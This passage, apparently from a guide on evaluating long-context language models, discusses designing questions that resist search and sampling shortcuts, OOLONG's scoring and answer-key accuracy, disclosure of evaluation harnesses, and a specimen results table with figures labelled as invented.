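The evaluator can publish the scores from all three treatments, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the disputed runs.

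### Writing questions that resist shortcuts

Good questions reduce the need for bans. Each of the following features blocks one shortcut and leaves at least one other open.

| Feature of the test | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that shares no words with the question | Searching for the question's own words | Guessing related names and searching for those |
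| Labels that depend on meaning | Counting lines that match a pattern | Keyword rules that are right most of the time |
| Exact totals instead of comparisons | Reading a sample and estimating | Errors that cancel out |
| Irregular formatting | Splitting the text into entries with a simple program | Searching for a telltale word, wherever it occurs |
| Fresh texts | Answering from memory | Every kind of search |

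**Evidence that shares no words with the question** works best as a control when the link between the two isn't common knowledge. A model can guess that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, but it has to read the entry explaining the name to learn that the harbour board's clerks called Tarrow Point "the old battery".

Models given the full input have limited trouble with labels that depend on meaning. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every line of OOLONG-synth, the scores of four models rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The models' main difficulty was picking out the relevant lines and adding them up. Labelling is the harder part for a system that can run code, because a short program can add up the labels perfectly once it has them. An evaluator could test such a system with and without the correct labels supplied, and the difference between its scores would show how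 much of its error comes from labelling.

**Exact totals** need a strict scoring rule, and OOLONG's rule for numbers is strict enough. An answer earns 0.75 to the power of its distance from the right number, so being off by one earns 0.75 and being off by ten earns about 0.06. If a category makes up a quarter of 3,182 lines, a system that counts it in 1,000 of them and scales up would earn only about 8 per cent of the credit on average. A sample of that size is often enough for a comparison, however.

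Exact totals also require a very accurate answer key. Bertsch and colleagues removed examples that two models had both labelled wrongly, up to 0.635 per cent of a dataset. In a text of 3,182 lines, that share would be about 20 lines, enough for a perfect reader's total to be marked wrong. Asking for the matching lines as well as the total would expose errors that cancel out, and it would make faults in the key easier to find.

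Real conversation naturally has **irregular formatting**. In the *Critical Role* transcripts, players discuss one spell over many turns, return to it much later, or revise what happened. A program that treats each utterance as a separate event would miscount. But players probably say "cast" when they cast a spell, so a search for that word could find many of the relevant passages. The answer key also takes a lot of work to make. OOLONG-real relies on statistics that fans compiled by hand and checked several times.

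Those statistics are also public, so some may be in a model's training data. **Fresh texts** avoid this problem until somebody publishes them. An evaluator can keep some texts private or generate new ones for each test, as with the invented harbour. However, a generator that reuses sentence patterns makes regex search easier.

One question can combine several of these features. For the harbour minutes, it might be "On which dates did the board act against its harbour master's advice, and how many times in all?" The clerks' varied wording makes the evidence hard to search for, each decision requires judgement, and the list of dates shows whether a correct total is based on the right decisions. A system can still answer the question by sending each year's minutes to a sub-call. That is a fair method if the claim is about the system, but an evaluator who wants to test the model's own use of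 a long context needs the full-input condition.

### What developers should disclose

In the web-search tests in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training open models, every model ran in the same harness, with a context window of 128,000 tokens and up to 200 tool calls per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The harness blocked websites that could leak the benchmarks' answers and scored runs normally even if some pages failed to load. Because live web pages change, the developers treat scores as comparable only if they come from the same testing period.

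A comparison can be uneven even when a developer describes its own set-up clearly. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports web research results for an agent built on a model with 35 billion parameters and given tools for searching, opening pages, running code and finding academic papers. For most rival models, it uses official scores where these exist. It calls this comparison stringent because the rivals ran in their standard configurations. But if those configurations had different tools, a higher score could come from the tools rather than the model.

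The same work tests LongBench v2 with the benchmark's official script, so a reader has to check the script to learn how the text reaches the model. Belcak and colleagues also report a LongBench v2 baseline, but their token counts suggest that the baseline worked in many steps. Two scores are therefore not necessarily comparable just because they come from the same benchmark. A developer should also state whether the whole text entered the context window and what happened to texts that didn't fit, and should report the tools, the output limit, the model behind any sub-calls and the cost.

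### A specimen results table

The table below shows how an evaluator might report one model's results under the four conditions. **All the figures are invented.** Each text has 250,000 tokens and fits in the model's window. The same model handles every call, with a limit of 20,000 output tokens and $2 per question. There are 100 questions of each kind: lookups such as the date of the lamp, exact totals such as the number of overrulings, and open questions that ask only whether anything looks wrong in a text with one planted contradiction.

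| Invented result | Full input only | Sequential reading | Search without sub-calls | Full tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups right | 81% | 74% | 96% | 97% |
| Exact totals right | 22% | 38% | 9% | 61% |
| Exact totals right, with keyword counts treated as failures | 22% | 38% | 2% | 52% |
| Planted contradictions found | 44% | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Median coverage, lookups | 100% | 100% | 1% | 2% |
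| Median coverage, exact totals | 100% | 100% | 6% | 97% |
| Questions without an answer | 11% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Average output tokens per question | 1,900 | 9,500 | 4,200 | 8,000 |
| Average cost per question | $1.04 | $1.25 | $0.20 | $0.89 |

The system scored 97 per cent on lookups but, according to the coverage figures, typically read only 2 per cent of the text for those questions. A developer who published only the score could give the impression that the model reads 250,000 tokens almost perfectly. When the model was given the full text, it answered 81 per cent of the same questions correctly, and in some of its failures it gave no answer rather than misreading the text.

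For exact totals, the system with full tools read nearly everything, and its lead over full input is too large to be due to chance. Nine of its 61 right answers came from keyword counts, so it scores 61 per cent if the evaluator accepts that method and 52 per cent otherwise. Full input did best on the planted contradictions, but its 13-point lead over full tools is slightly less than two standard errors. The evaluator would need more than 100 open questions to establish that this model detects more with the whole text in its context window.
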